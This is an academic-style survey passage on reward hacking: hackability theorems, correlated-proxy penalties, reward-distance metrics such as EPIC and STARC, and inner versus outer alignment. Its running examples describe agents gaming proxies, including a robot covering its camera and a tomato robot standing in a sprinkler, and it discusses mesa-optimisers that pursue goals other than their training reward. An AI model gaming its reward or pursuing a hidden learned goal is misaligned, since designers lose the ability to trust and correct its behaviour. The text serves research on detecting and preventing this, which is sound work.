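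In this example the robot's choice of rooms is fixed. If it can also choose at random, even [1, 1, 0] becomes hackable. Suppose one policy always cleans just the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and adds the attic half the time. The first has a value of 1 under both functions. The second has a true value of 1.5 but a proxy value of 0.5.

### The main theorem

Skalse and colleagues prove that randomisation has this effect in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies the same way or at least one of them gives every policy the same value. The paper's abstract mentions only the second case, in which it calls the reward function constant.

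The proof relies on visit counts. A policy's visit count for a state and an action, F(s, a), is the expected number of times the agent takes that action in that state, with later times discounted. The value of a policy is the sum of all rewards, each multiplied by its visit count:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

We can picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. Because the formula is linear, all policies with the same value under a given reward function lie on a flat surface, with better policies on one side and worse ones on the other.

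If a policy gives every action a nonzero probability, we can draw a surface of equal value through its point for each reward function. If the two surfaces cross, they divide the space around the point into four wedges. In two of them, one function's value is higher than at the point and the other's is lower. Small changes to the action probabilities can move the point in any direction the environment permits, so some policies lie in these two wedges and the pair is hackable. The pair can therefore be unhackable only if the surfaces coincide, or if one function has no such surface because it gives all policies the same value. When the surfaces coincide and both values rise in the same direction, linearity makes the two functions order all policies the same way. If the values rise in opposite directions, the pair is hackable.

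The office robot acts only once, so its visit counts are the probabilities of its three actions. Suppose the proxy reward is 0 for doing nothing, 1 for cleaning and −0.5 for covering the camera, while the designer's true utilities are 0, 1 and −1. The proxy ranks the three actions correctly, but its penalty for covering the camera is too small. A policy that cleans 40% of the time and covers the camera 60% of the time has a proxy value of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and a true value of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so it is better than doing nothing under the proxy but worse under the designer's utilities.

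The theorem still applies if we consider only nearly optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones. It holds for any set that contains some policy and all sufficiently small variations of it, as both of these sets do.

Mistaken beliefs can also reverse a ranking of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies agents that have the right reward function but plan with a wrong model of the environment. It proves that two models always rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless they order all policies the same way or one of them makes all policies equally good. Suppose some small change to a policy raises its value under one model and lowers it under the other. Then a small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction give two policies that the models rank in opposite orders. If no such change exists for any policy, one of the two exceptions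 holds. The same argument proves the theorem on reward functions.

The paper also gives a limit on how large these reversals can be. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the two models' probabilities for the next state differ by at most one percentage point in total. If the models rank two policies in opposite orders at γ = 0.9, at least one model must put the gap between them at 0.83 or less, out of a possible total of 10. At γ = 0.99, the limit rises to about 50 out of 100, because small errors accumulate over a longer horizon.

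### Finite sets of policies

The theorem no longer applies if the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, such as the policies that never randomise in a finite environment. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any such list and any true reward function, there is an unhackable proxy that orders the policies differently from the true reward and does not rank them all equal.

To find one, they gradually turn the true reward function into its exact opposite. All preferences are reversed by the end, so at some point a preference must first become a tie. The function at that point has not yet reversed any preference. For the office robot with its three fixed actions, one example is the proxy 0, 1, 0. It ranks cleaning highest, as the designer does, but ranks doing nothing and covering the camera equally.

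The original theorem requires only that two policies on the list have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* points out that the visit counts must also not all lie on one line. With just two policies, for example, a proxy can only agree with the true preference, reverse it, or be indifferent between the two. The correction is small, since the visit counts for longer lists of policies rarely all lie on one line.

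A simplification is harder to find, because it must also keep every tie between policies under the true reward function. Reward functions also cannot produce every ordering of policies. In one environment with two states and two actions, Skalse and colleagues counted 24 ways to rank the four deterministic policies and found that reward functions could produce only 12 of them.

The result for finite lists offers little reassurance in practice. It guarantees that some unhackable proxy exists, but that proxy may differ from the true reward function by only a single tie, and a designer would need to know the true ordering to recognise it. Reinforcement learning also commonly trains policies that randomise, adjusting their probabilities in small steps, so the conditions of the main theorem apply again.

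### Is the definition too strict?

If nearly every proxy is hackable, knowing that a proxy is hackable does not help a designer choose between proxies. The lenient proxy for the office robot is hackable, but a robot that optimises it fully will always clean, which is what the designer wants. Near that best policy, the disagreements between the proxy and the true utility function are also tiny. Cleaning 98% of the time and covering 2% of the time has a true value of 0.96 and a proxy value of 0.97. Cleaning 96.5% of the time and otherwise doing nothing has a value of 0.965 under both. The proxy therefore ranks the first policy higher, although its true value is 0.005 lower.

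Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It treats the proxy and true reward functions alike, although a policy with a high proxy reward and a low true reward is much more worrying than the opposite, which training on the proxy is unlikely to find. They note, for example, that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They suggest counting only reversals that reduce the true reward by more than some minimum, or weighting reversals by how likely training is to encounter them.

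They still conclude that a reward function for a narrow task will almost always be hackable, because it is a proxy for everything else people value, and that the same is true of a reward function learned from human feedback. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before deployment. This advice is sound, but the many known cases of reward hacking support it more than the theorem does. The theorem shows only that a harmful change is possible, not that training will make it.

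### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that a useful definition must separate reasonable proxies from functions unrelated to the designer's goal. Optimising the opposite of the true reward leads to terrible results, but nobody would call it a hacked proxy. They also reject the assumption that the proxy is wrong by at most a fixed amount, as do Everitt and colleagues in their work on corrupt rewards.

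Laidlaw and colleagues' alternative starts from how designers choose proxies. Someone who wants to reduce commuting times might reward self-driving cars for the average speed of traffic, because speed and short commutes go together when people drive normally. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore choose a reference policy, such as ordinary driving, and require that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation r over the situations and actions that this policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy. In their traffic simulation, self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps to a highway. This raised the average speed by keeping traffic on the highway fast, but the drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

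The reference policy provides the reference distribution that Everitt and Hutter's definition does not specify. If we shift and scale both functions to have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1 under the reference policy, the average squared difference between them is 2 − 2r, where r is their correlation. Correlation is therefore closely related to Everitt and Hutter's measure, but it averages over the reference policy's behaviour rather than the agent's.

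Suppose the office robot's reference policy does nothing 50% of the time, cleans 45% of the time and covers the camera 5% of the time. With the original proxy, which assigns 2 to covering the camera, the correlation between the proxy and true utility is 0.38. The reference policy has a true utility of 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40. A robot that optimises the proxy always covers the camera, which is reward hacking because its true utility of −1 is lower than the reference policy's.

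The correlation depends heavily on how often the reference policy covers the camera. In each row below, that policy does nothing half of the time.

| Cleans | Covers the camera | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 1 |
| 49% | 1% | 0.83 |
| 45% | 5% | 0.38 |
| 40% | 10% | 0.05 |

The proxy is the same in every row, and optimising it always leads to a true utility of −1. A high correlation is therefore good evidence about behaviour like the reference policy's, but not about what a more capable robot might discover.

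### Staying close to the reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues use the correlation to limit how far optimisation can go wrong. Let p be the share of its time, with later steps discounted, that a new policy spends on a given action in a given state, and q the reference policy's share. The chi-squared divergence adds up the squared differences, and gives more weight to whatever the reference policy rarely does:

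χ² = Σ (p − q)²/q

Their theorem then states that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

Each gain is the improvement in its reward over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. The theorem covers a policy only if everything it does is something the reference policy sometimes does.

To prove the theorem, we scale both rewards as above and subtract r times the true reward from the proxy reward. The difference has mean 0 and variance 1 − r² under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can shift the mean of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The proxy gain can therefore exceed r times the true gain by at most √((1 − r²)χ²), and rearranging gives the theorem.

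Laidlaw and colleagues propose training the agent to maximise the bracketed expression, which is the proxy gain minus a penalty for unusual behaviour. If the result is above 0, the true reward must have improved. With the 5% reference policy, the office robot's options compare as follows.

| Policy | True utility | Proxy gain | Penalty | Gain minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
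| Always clean | 1 | 0.76 | 1.02 | −0.26 |
| Clean 81%, cover 19% | 0.62 | 1.09 | 1.01 | 0.08 |
| Always cover | −1 | 2.46 | 4.04 | −1.58 |

The penalty prevents the worst outcome. The highest-scoring policy, in the third row, is better for the designer than the reference policy, but the robot now covers its camera almost four times as often as before. Always cleaning, the policy the designer would like best, scores below the reference policy. The method avoids reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it but does not remove the incentive to cover the camera.

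It can also fail to find an improvement that exists. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every correlation between 0 and 1, there is an environment where some permitted policy is better than the reference policy under both rewards, but no policy scores above 0.

They tested the method in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and a robot that waters tomatoes, and on a language model trained with human feedback. The pandemic proxy left out the political harm of restrictions, the insulin proxy gave the price of insulin more weight than the patient's health, and the tomato robot earned extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants looked watered. For the language model, a large reward model served as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. In all five cases, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but optimising it without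 a penalty gave a lower true reward than the reference policy. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, in thousands for traffic and insulin. Higher is better.

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy without penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Usual penalty | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
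| Chi-squared penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

The standard penalty for language models uses the KL divergence to compare the probabilities of actions in each state, and ignores which states the agent reaches. In the insulin simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the reference policy by this measure, but the patient's glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on action probabilities cannot in general guarantee an improvement in true reward. For chatbots that give a single response, the two ways of comparing policies are equivalent, so the advantage comes only from using chi-squared.

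These results show that the method can work, but they somewhat overstate how well all the penalties would perform in practice. The table shows results for each method at its best penalty strength, which a designer who cannot measure the true reward could not identify this way. Beating the reference policy is also a modest standard. In the pandemic simulation, the chi-squared penalty achieved only about a ninth of the improvement possible from training on the true reward, leaving much of the regret.

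Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, argue that the guarantee is weak and derive a better one. They consider every reward function that has the given correlation with the proxy, and train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. For the office robot, this leads to nearly the same policy, with 82% of the time spent cleaning and 18% covering. But the guaranteed true utility rises from 0.52 to 0.64, which is exactly the true utility the robot achieves. In experiments in five environments, their policies had higher worst-case rewards than those of Laidlaw and colleagues. Liu and colleagues also note that the correlation places no limit on the reward for anything the reference policy never does. Both methods need an estimate of r, so someone has to judge a sample of the reference policy's behaviour by the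 true reward.

A reference policy can also help to correct the proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method in which people compare the behaviour of an agent trained on the proxy with that of a reference policy, and their choices are used to learn a correction to the proxy. When a person's choice conflicts with the proxy, the correction mainly lowers the reward for the behaviour the person rejected, since most known cases of reward hacking involve rewards that are too high. If the office robot covers its camera, people will prefer the reference policy's behaviour, and the reward for covering the camera will fall. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, this method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward function from scratch. Unlike a penalty for unusual behaviour, a successful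 correction leaves the robot free to clean every time.

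## Distances between reward functions

Nearly every proxy is hackable, so a designer choosing between two proxies needs to know how badly each one disagrees with the true reward function. A distance between reward functions measures this disagreement. It should be 0 when two functions rank all policies the same way, and large when optimising one could produce a policy that scores badly under the other.

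### Why plain numerical distance fails

Skalse and Abate point out that equivalent reward functions can be arbitrarily far apart, and opposite ones arbitrarily close, under the most obvious measure, Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared differences). The office robot's true utilities are 0 for doing nothing, 1 for cleaning and −1 for covering its camera. Multiplying these by 100 gives a function that is about 140 away from the original, although it ranks every policy the same way. The functions (0, 0.01, −0.01) and (0, −0.01, 0.01) are only about 0.03 apart, although one favours cleaning and the other favours covering the camera.

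The fix is to replace each reward function with a standard representative of all the functions equivalent to it, scale the representatives to the same size, and then measure the distance between them.

### EPIC

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced a distance of this kind called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). Until then, researchers had usually judged a learned reward function by training a policy on it and observing the policy's behavior. With that method, they couldn't tell whether a bad result came from the reward function or from failed training, and they tested the function in only one environment. For example, if a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned function ranks A first and C second, the agent will correctly go to A when it can, but will go to C instead of B when A is unreachable.

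EPIC's standard representative removes potential shaping, the adjustment that rewards an agent for moving to states of higher potential:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here s, a and s′ are a particular state, action and next state. S and S′ are independent random draws from a fixed distribution over states, and A is a random draw from a fixed distribution over actions. The formula subtracts the average reward for a step that starts in s, adds the discounted average for a step that starts in s′, and subtracts a constant.

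Consider again the robot that moves between a hall with potential 0 and a kitchen doorway with potential 5, where γ = 0.9 and shaping is the only source of reward. Moving to the doorway earns 4.5, moving back earns −5, staying in the hall earns 0 and staying in the doorway earns −0.5. If both states are equally likely, the average is 2.25 for steps from the hall, −2.75 for steps from the doorway and −0.25 overall. The reward for moving to the doorway becomes

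4.5 + 0.9 × (−2.75) − 2.25 − 0.9 × (−0.25) = 0

The other three steps also come to 0, so the shaped function has the same representative as one that never gives any reward.

EPIC then takes the correlation ρ (rho) between the two representatives over a reference distribution of steps, and turns it into what Gleave and colleagues call the Pearson distance:

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Correlation ignores scale, so this formula handles scaling and measures the distance in one step. The distance is 0 when the correlation is 1, and 1 when the correlation is −1.

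Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the regret of an agent that optimises the wrong function perfectly:

regret ≤ 16K × ‖R‖ × distance/(1 − γ)

‖R‖ is the overall size of the true reward. K must be large enough that no step is more than K times as likely under either function's optimal policy as under the reference distribution. The bound is loose. If the true reward is always 1 or −1, regret can't exceed 2/(1 − γ) whatever the distance, so the bound is informative only for distances below 1/(8K). If an optimal policy has a robot always cover its camera, and this happens in only 1% of steps under the reference distribution, K is at least 100 and the distance would have to be below 0.00125.

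The distance predicted results much better than this in an experiment where an agent had to get around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned reward functions in four ways. They also wrote a fifth reward function, Mirage, to make the distance misleading. It matches the true reward except near one remote spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. They estimated distances from the true reward using random movement, an expert's movement and a mixture of the two, then trained new policies in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. Returns are averages over nine runs, and higher is better.

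| Reward function | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True return, original maze | True return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
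| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Learned functions at a small distance from the true reward also gave good returns in both mazes. Under random or expert movement, however, Mirage looked closer than any of them, although training on it gave one of the worst results. Only the mixture, which often got past the wall and then strayed from the goal, visited the remote spot enough to reveal Mirage's fault. Gleave and colleagues recommend a reference distribution that covers all plausible steps, which was easier to choose here because they had placed the mirage themselves.

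### DARD

EPIC pairs states at random, so it evaluates rewards for steps that can't happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The training data for a learned reward function contains nothing like this, so the function's output there is arbitrary, yet it affects the distance.

Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of the environment to draw the next states:

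C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

Here S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ is one that can follow s′. The last term may still pair two states that never follow each other, but such pairs are at least close to possible steps. In simulations of navigation with several agents and of a robotic arm, DARD predicted the performance of trained policies better than EPIC did when the reward functions were learned. Wulfe and colleagues prove that shaping does not change DARD distances, but give no bound on regret.

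### STARC

A third change also preserves the ranking of policies: redistributing reward over the possible next states without altering the average. Neither EPIC nor DARD removes it. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that do, called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics. One of their standard representatives is

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s)

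S′ is the next state in the actual environment, and V is the expected return under R of a fixed policy, such as acting at random. The result is the advantage of taking action a once and then following the fixed policy, over following it from the start. Averaging over S′ removes redistribution, and the V terms remove shaping.

Next, we divide each representative by its length, unless it is 0 everywhere, and measure the gap:

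distance = ½ × ‖ c(R₁)/‖c(R₁)‖ − c(R₂)/‖c(R₂)‖ ‖

The double bars stand for Euclidean length, and the ½ keeps the distance between 0 and 1. Other definitions of length also give STARC metrics.

### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues judge a distance by how it relates to worst-case regret. Suppose someone replaces one policy with another that the proxy rates at least as highly. Worst-case regret is the most true reward this could cost, as a share of the range between the best and worst policies. A distance d is sound if some constant U guarantees that

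worst-case regret ≤ U × d

for every pair of reward functions, and complete if some positive constant L guarantees that

worst-case regret ≥ L × d

A measure of distance between reward functions is sound if a small distance guarantees a small worst-case regret, and complete if a small worst-case regret guarantees a small distance. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC metric has both properties in any environment with finitely many states and actions. The proof represents each reward function by the direction in the space of visit counts in which its value rises fastest. As the angle between two such directions widens, a policy can lose more true reward without losing any proxy reward, and the STARC distance also grows.

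Any two distances d and d′ with both properties agree up to constant factors. If L′ is the completeness constant of d′, then L′ × d′ is at most the worst-case regret, which is at most U × d. So d′ is at most (U/L′) × d, and swapping d and d′ in the argument bounds d in terms of d′.

The office robot example shows how closely distance and worst-case regret can correlate. The proxies below all assign a reward of 0 to doing nothing and 1 to cleaning, and the three actions have equal weight.

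| Proxy reward for covering the camera | Correlation with true utility | Distance | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (correct) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 | 1 |

In the third row, a policy that always covers the camera gets the same proxy reward as one that cleans half the time and otherwise does nothing. Switching from the second policy to the first lowers the true reward by 1.5, out of a range of 2. But a robot that fully optimises this proxy will clean and have zero regret, so worst-case regret is as strict a standard as hackability.

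Constant factors can also be large. If we weight doing nothing, cleaning and covering at 50%, 49% and 1%, we still get a STARC metric for this robot. However, the distance in the last row falls from 0.87 to 0.29, while the worst-case regret stays at 1. The designer therefore still has to choose a reference distribution, although the effect of that choice is now limited. A designer who wants a numerical guarantee needs the value of U as well as the distance.

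### The case against EPIC, and for it

Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC is neither sound nor complete. For example, suppose a lamp turns on or off at random after each of the robot's actions. One reward function is the true utility function and the other is its negative, except that both also add 100 when the lamp is on and subtract 100 when it is off. The lamp terms average to 0 whatever the robot does, so the two functions rank all policies in opposite orders. Yet the shared lamp term makes them almost perfectly correlated, so their EPIC distance is only 0.008. If instead both functions contain the true utility but have opposite lamp terms, they rank all policies the same way, but their EPIC distance is almost 1. A STARC metric averages out the lamp terms and gives a distance of 1 for the first pair and 0 for the second.

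This is consistent with the regret bound for EPIC, which is proportional to the size of the reward. The lamp makes the rewards enormous without giving the robot anything more to gain or lose. Skalse and colleagues argue that regret should instead be compared with the range of achievable returns. That seems right for a designer with a particular environment in mind.

But the lamp may not stay random. If the robot learned to reach the switch, the first two functions would both value keeping the lamp on far more than cleaning, and a distance close to 0 would be reasonable. Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC for such changes. It needs no model of the environment, and its regret bound holds in other environments as long as the reference distribution covers the steps that optimal policies take there.

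The STARC distance between two reward functions can change completely when the environment changes. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a slippery grid where an agent that tries to go right moves right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one, and both reverse the signs for moves to the left. Both functions then average 1 for going right and −1 for going left, so they are equivalent on the slippery grid. If the grid stops being slippery, the agent can only move straight, so the functions become opposites and their STARC distance jumps from 0 to 1.

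This defence leaves one objection to EPIC unanswered. Suppose a reward function rewards only one action in one state, giving either 1 or 0.1 depending on the next state, and a second function swaps the two amounts. In every environment, both functions rank policies by how often they take that action, but their EPIC distance is not 0. DARD has a similar problem. In an environment where three states follow each other in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does, two functions can have a positive DARD distance even if they differ only on impossible steps.

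### The STARC experiments

To compare the measures, Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.95, and several random reward functions for each environment. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions, they calculated how well each of 223 measures correlated with the regret from optimising one function when the other is the true one.

| Measure | Correlation with regret |
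|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC, Euclidean length | 0.856 |
| STARC, sum of absolute values as length | 0.873 |

Their representative did better than EPIC's in 40 of 42 combinations of scaling and distance, and eight of the ten best measures used it. The choice of length also mattered. The correlation for EPIC's representative fell to 0.052 when lengths depended only on the largest weighted one-step value. The test suits STARC metrics because the regret comes from the same environment whose transitions they use. It does not test how well a distance predicts regret after the environment changes, which is the main advantage claimed for EPIC.

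A second experiment estimated distances by sampling in Reacher, a simulation with a continuous range of states. Without the factor of ½, the scale runs from 0 to 2.

| Function compared with the true reward | Estimated distance | Exact distance |
|---|---|---|
| The true reward with random shaping | 0.90 | 0 |
| True reward plus a second, less important target | 1.26 | not given |
| Random function | 1.38 | about 1.41 if unrelated |
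| Negative of the true reward | 1.71 | 2 |

The estimates are in the right order, but the one for an equivalent function is nearly half the maximum. Skalse and colleagues suggest that noise always adds to the distance, but that would not explain why the estimate for the negative is too low. More likely, noise weakens every correlation, positive or negative, and so pulls all the estimates towards 1.41. Either way, sampled distances may be accurate enough to rank reward functions but not to use in a regret bound.

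### The link to the 2018 measure

The papers on EPIC and STARC do not mention Everitt and Hutter's measure of misalignment, but we can derive a close connection. Their measure averages |U − C|, the gap between the agent's and the designer's scaled utility functions, over what the agent does. Suppose we replace the average absolute difference with the root mean square, and use one reference distribution for both scaling and averaging, as we did for Laidlaw and colleagues' correlation. Then

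E[(U − C)²] = E[U²] + E[C²] − 2E[UC] = 2 − 2ρ

because both mean squares are 1 and the mean product of two functions scaled this way is their correlation. So

misalignment = √(2(1 − ρ)) = 2 × √((1 − ρ)/2)

which is twice the Pearson distance. For the camera robot with its original proxy and equal odds, the correlation is −0.5, the root-mean-square gap is √3 ≈ 1.73 and the distance is 0.87. The average absolute difference under the same odds is 1.63. It can never exceed the root mean square, so twice the Pearson distance is an upper limit on Everitt and Hutter's version when one distribution serves both purposes.

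With one fixed distribution, the distance no longer depends on what the robot does, so a robot that cleans and one that covers its camera get the same distance if they have the same utility function. But Proposition 4 no longer applies, because it needs an average over the agent's own behaviour. Soundness gives a different guarantee, which covers every policy the proxy might favour.

The 2018 measure also scores whole histories, while EPIC scores single steps after removing shaping. Gleave and colleagues tested the Pearson distance between the total rewards of whole episodes, which is closer to the 2018 measure. This distance can wrongly separate equivalent reward functions when episodes can start in different states, because the potential of the starting state stays in the total. In one simulation, it put two equivalent functions 0.56 apart.

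Everitt and Hutter's measure has the same weakness. Suppose the office robot cleans half the time and otherwise does nothing, and it rains on half of all mornings. If the robot's utility function is the designer's plus 10 for a rainy morning, the two functions rank all policies the same way, since the robot can't affect the weather. But their correlation over histories is only 0.10, and the root-mean-square gap is 1.34.

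By this formula, reward functions with a correlation of 0.9 are 0.22 apart, and those with a correlation of 0.5 are 0.5 apart. Unrelated reward functions, with a correlation of 0, are √½ ≈ 0.71 apart under both EPIC and the STARC metric that halves the Euclidean distance. Skalse and Abate use that STARC metric but say that nearly unrelated functions are about 0.5 apart. By their definition, 0.5 is the distance between an ordinary reward function and one that gives all policies the same value, because the second stays at 0 instead of being scaled to length 1.

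### Both functions must be known

Calculating any of these distances requires both reward functions, or at least their values on a sample of steps. This suits benchmarks, where researchers choose the true reward. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends distances for data that includes true rewards, since they can be calculated without training a policy. Even then, an exact calculation is feasible only in small environments. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that EPIC's representative requires the reward of every possible step, so larger problems need estimates from samples.

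Gleave and colleagues concede that the true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing reward models that come from different methods or data, and reason that a large cluster of similar models is more likely to be correct. This would expose errors specific to one method but not errors that all the models share. If every model learned from people who mistook a covered camera for a clean room, the models would be close to each other but far from the true reward.

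When the true reward is available but hard to consult, researchers can build a substitute once and compare many models with it. By the triangle inequality, if the substitute is within 0.05 of the true reward, any model within 0.1 of the substitute is within 0.15 of the true reward.

A distance also compares only reward functions, and a policy trained alongside a reward function may be better or worse than that function. In the maze experiment, the two reward functions learned from demonstrations were far from the true reward, and new policies trained on them had true returns of −27.3 and −30.7. But the policies that the learning method had trained alongside those functions had true returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as a policy trained on the true reward.

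## The training reward and the goal a trained agent pursues

To calculate Everitt and Hutter's measure of misalignment, a designer needs the agent's utility function. Using the training reward as that function assumes that the trained policy optimises the reward, but a policy can earn high reward throughout training while pursuing something else.

### Why reward does not determine the goal

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what a designer optimises a system to do from what the system itself optimises for. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because someone searched for a shape that would do so, but the cap does not pursue anything. For a reinforcement learner, the argument that these two things can differ goes as follows:

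1. Training uses the reward to change the policy. After the agent acts, an algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to high reward more likely.
2. The policy does not consult the reward function when it acts. It only turns observations into actions. Once training is over, engineers could delete the reward function and the agent would behave exactly as before.
3. If the agent pursues a goal, that goal must therefore lie in the network. The reward affects it only through the changes made during training.
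4. Many different goals would have earned the same reward in training.
5. The reward therefore does not determine the goal, even if the reward function expresses the designer's wishes perfectly.

The fourth step is easiest to see in an example from Hubinger and colleagues. An agent learns to find doors in mazes, and all the doors happen to be red. Its reward function is

O_base = 1 if the agent reaches a door, 0 otherwise

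but a different function gives the same reward in every training maze:

O_alt = 1 if the agent reaches something red, 0 otherwise

In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent might go to either. More training in the original mazes would not help, because reaching doors and reaching red objects would both keep earning full reward. Which goal the agent learns depends on its inductive biases, meaning the patterns its network and training algorithm pick up most readily.

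The second step is not true of every agent. The essay *two notions of a goal* points out that learning and acting are separate only in an agent whose training stops, while people and other continual learners do both at once. A designer could also include the reward in what the agent observes. Finally, the conclusion does not rule out a policy that learns how its reward comes about and aims for whatever it predicts will earn more, even if it never has access to the reward function.

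### Inner and outer alignment

Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word "optimiser" for a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score highly by some objective represented inside the system. Training algorithms are optimisers in this sense. If training produces a network that also is one, they call the network a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" being a proposed opposite of "meta") and distinguish three objectives:

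- The base objective is what the training algorithm selects for. In reinforcement learning, this is usually the expected total reward.
- The mesa-objective is what the network uses in its own search.
- The behavioural objective is what the system appears to optimise, judged from what it does.

Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, which is 1 for behaving exactly as a bottle cap does and 0 for anything else, so Hubinger and colleagues don't consider it informative to find such an objective for a system that performs no search. The agent's utility function in Everitt and Hutter's measure corresponds to the mesa-objective if the network has one. Otherwise, the closest equivalent is a behavioural objective.

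These terms divide alignment into two problems. Outer alignment means closing the gap between what the designer wants and the base objective, and inner alignment means closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. EPIC, STARC and similar distances usually measure the outer gap, because they compare the true reward function with the one used in training. The maze agent that goes to red objects has a correct reward function, so its only gap is the inner one. Hubinger and colleagues call such an agent pseudo-aligned, because its objective agrees with the reward on past training data but not in every situation it could meet. They note that designers could avoid the inner problem if they could reliably prevent mesa-optimisers from arising.

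By the triangle inequality, misalignment can be no larger than the sum of the two gaps, but it can be smaller. Suppose the office robot's proxy gives 2 points for covering the camera, but the robot trains only in rooms where it can't reach the camera and learns to value a clean room just as its designer does. If the three actions are equally likely, the Pearson distance from the proxy to the designer's utility function is 0.87, and so is the distance from the proxy to the robot's. The distance between the robot's utility function and the designer's is 0.

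Closing both gaps is therefore sufficient but not necessary. *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem* (2023), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), summarises a related objection from an essay by the researcher Alex Turner. Turner criticises the strategy of capturing what people want in a loss function (the quantity that training minimises), training the AI on it, and getting the AI to care only about that objective. Turner argues that each step involves either a serious difficulty that designers could avoid or an assumption they don't need.

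### Reward as a reinforcer

The objection builds on *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), which defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. The essay predicts that deep reinforcement learning will not produce agents that value their reward signal above all else. It also claims that reward is not a kind of utility function, because a utility function expresses how good outcomes are, whereas reward strengthens the computations that led to it.

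Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever was active in the robot's network, such as routines for recognising trash and picking it up. If the robot later discovers what the button does, it could seize the button, but it has no motive to, because no earlier press strengthened a tendency to act for the button's sake. It may even have a reason not to, since a robot that cares about putting trash away can foresee that pressing the button would make it care about pressing the button. The "realistic" chess player of Everitt and colleagues refuses to replace its utility function for the same reason.

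Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not favour agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. If an agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people don't primarily want to do that.

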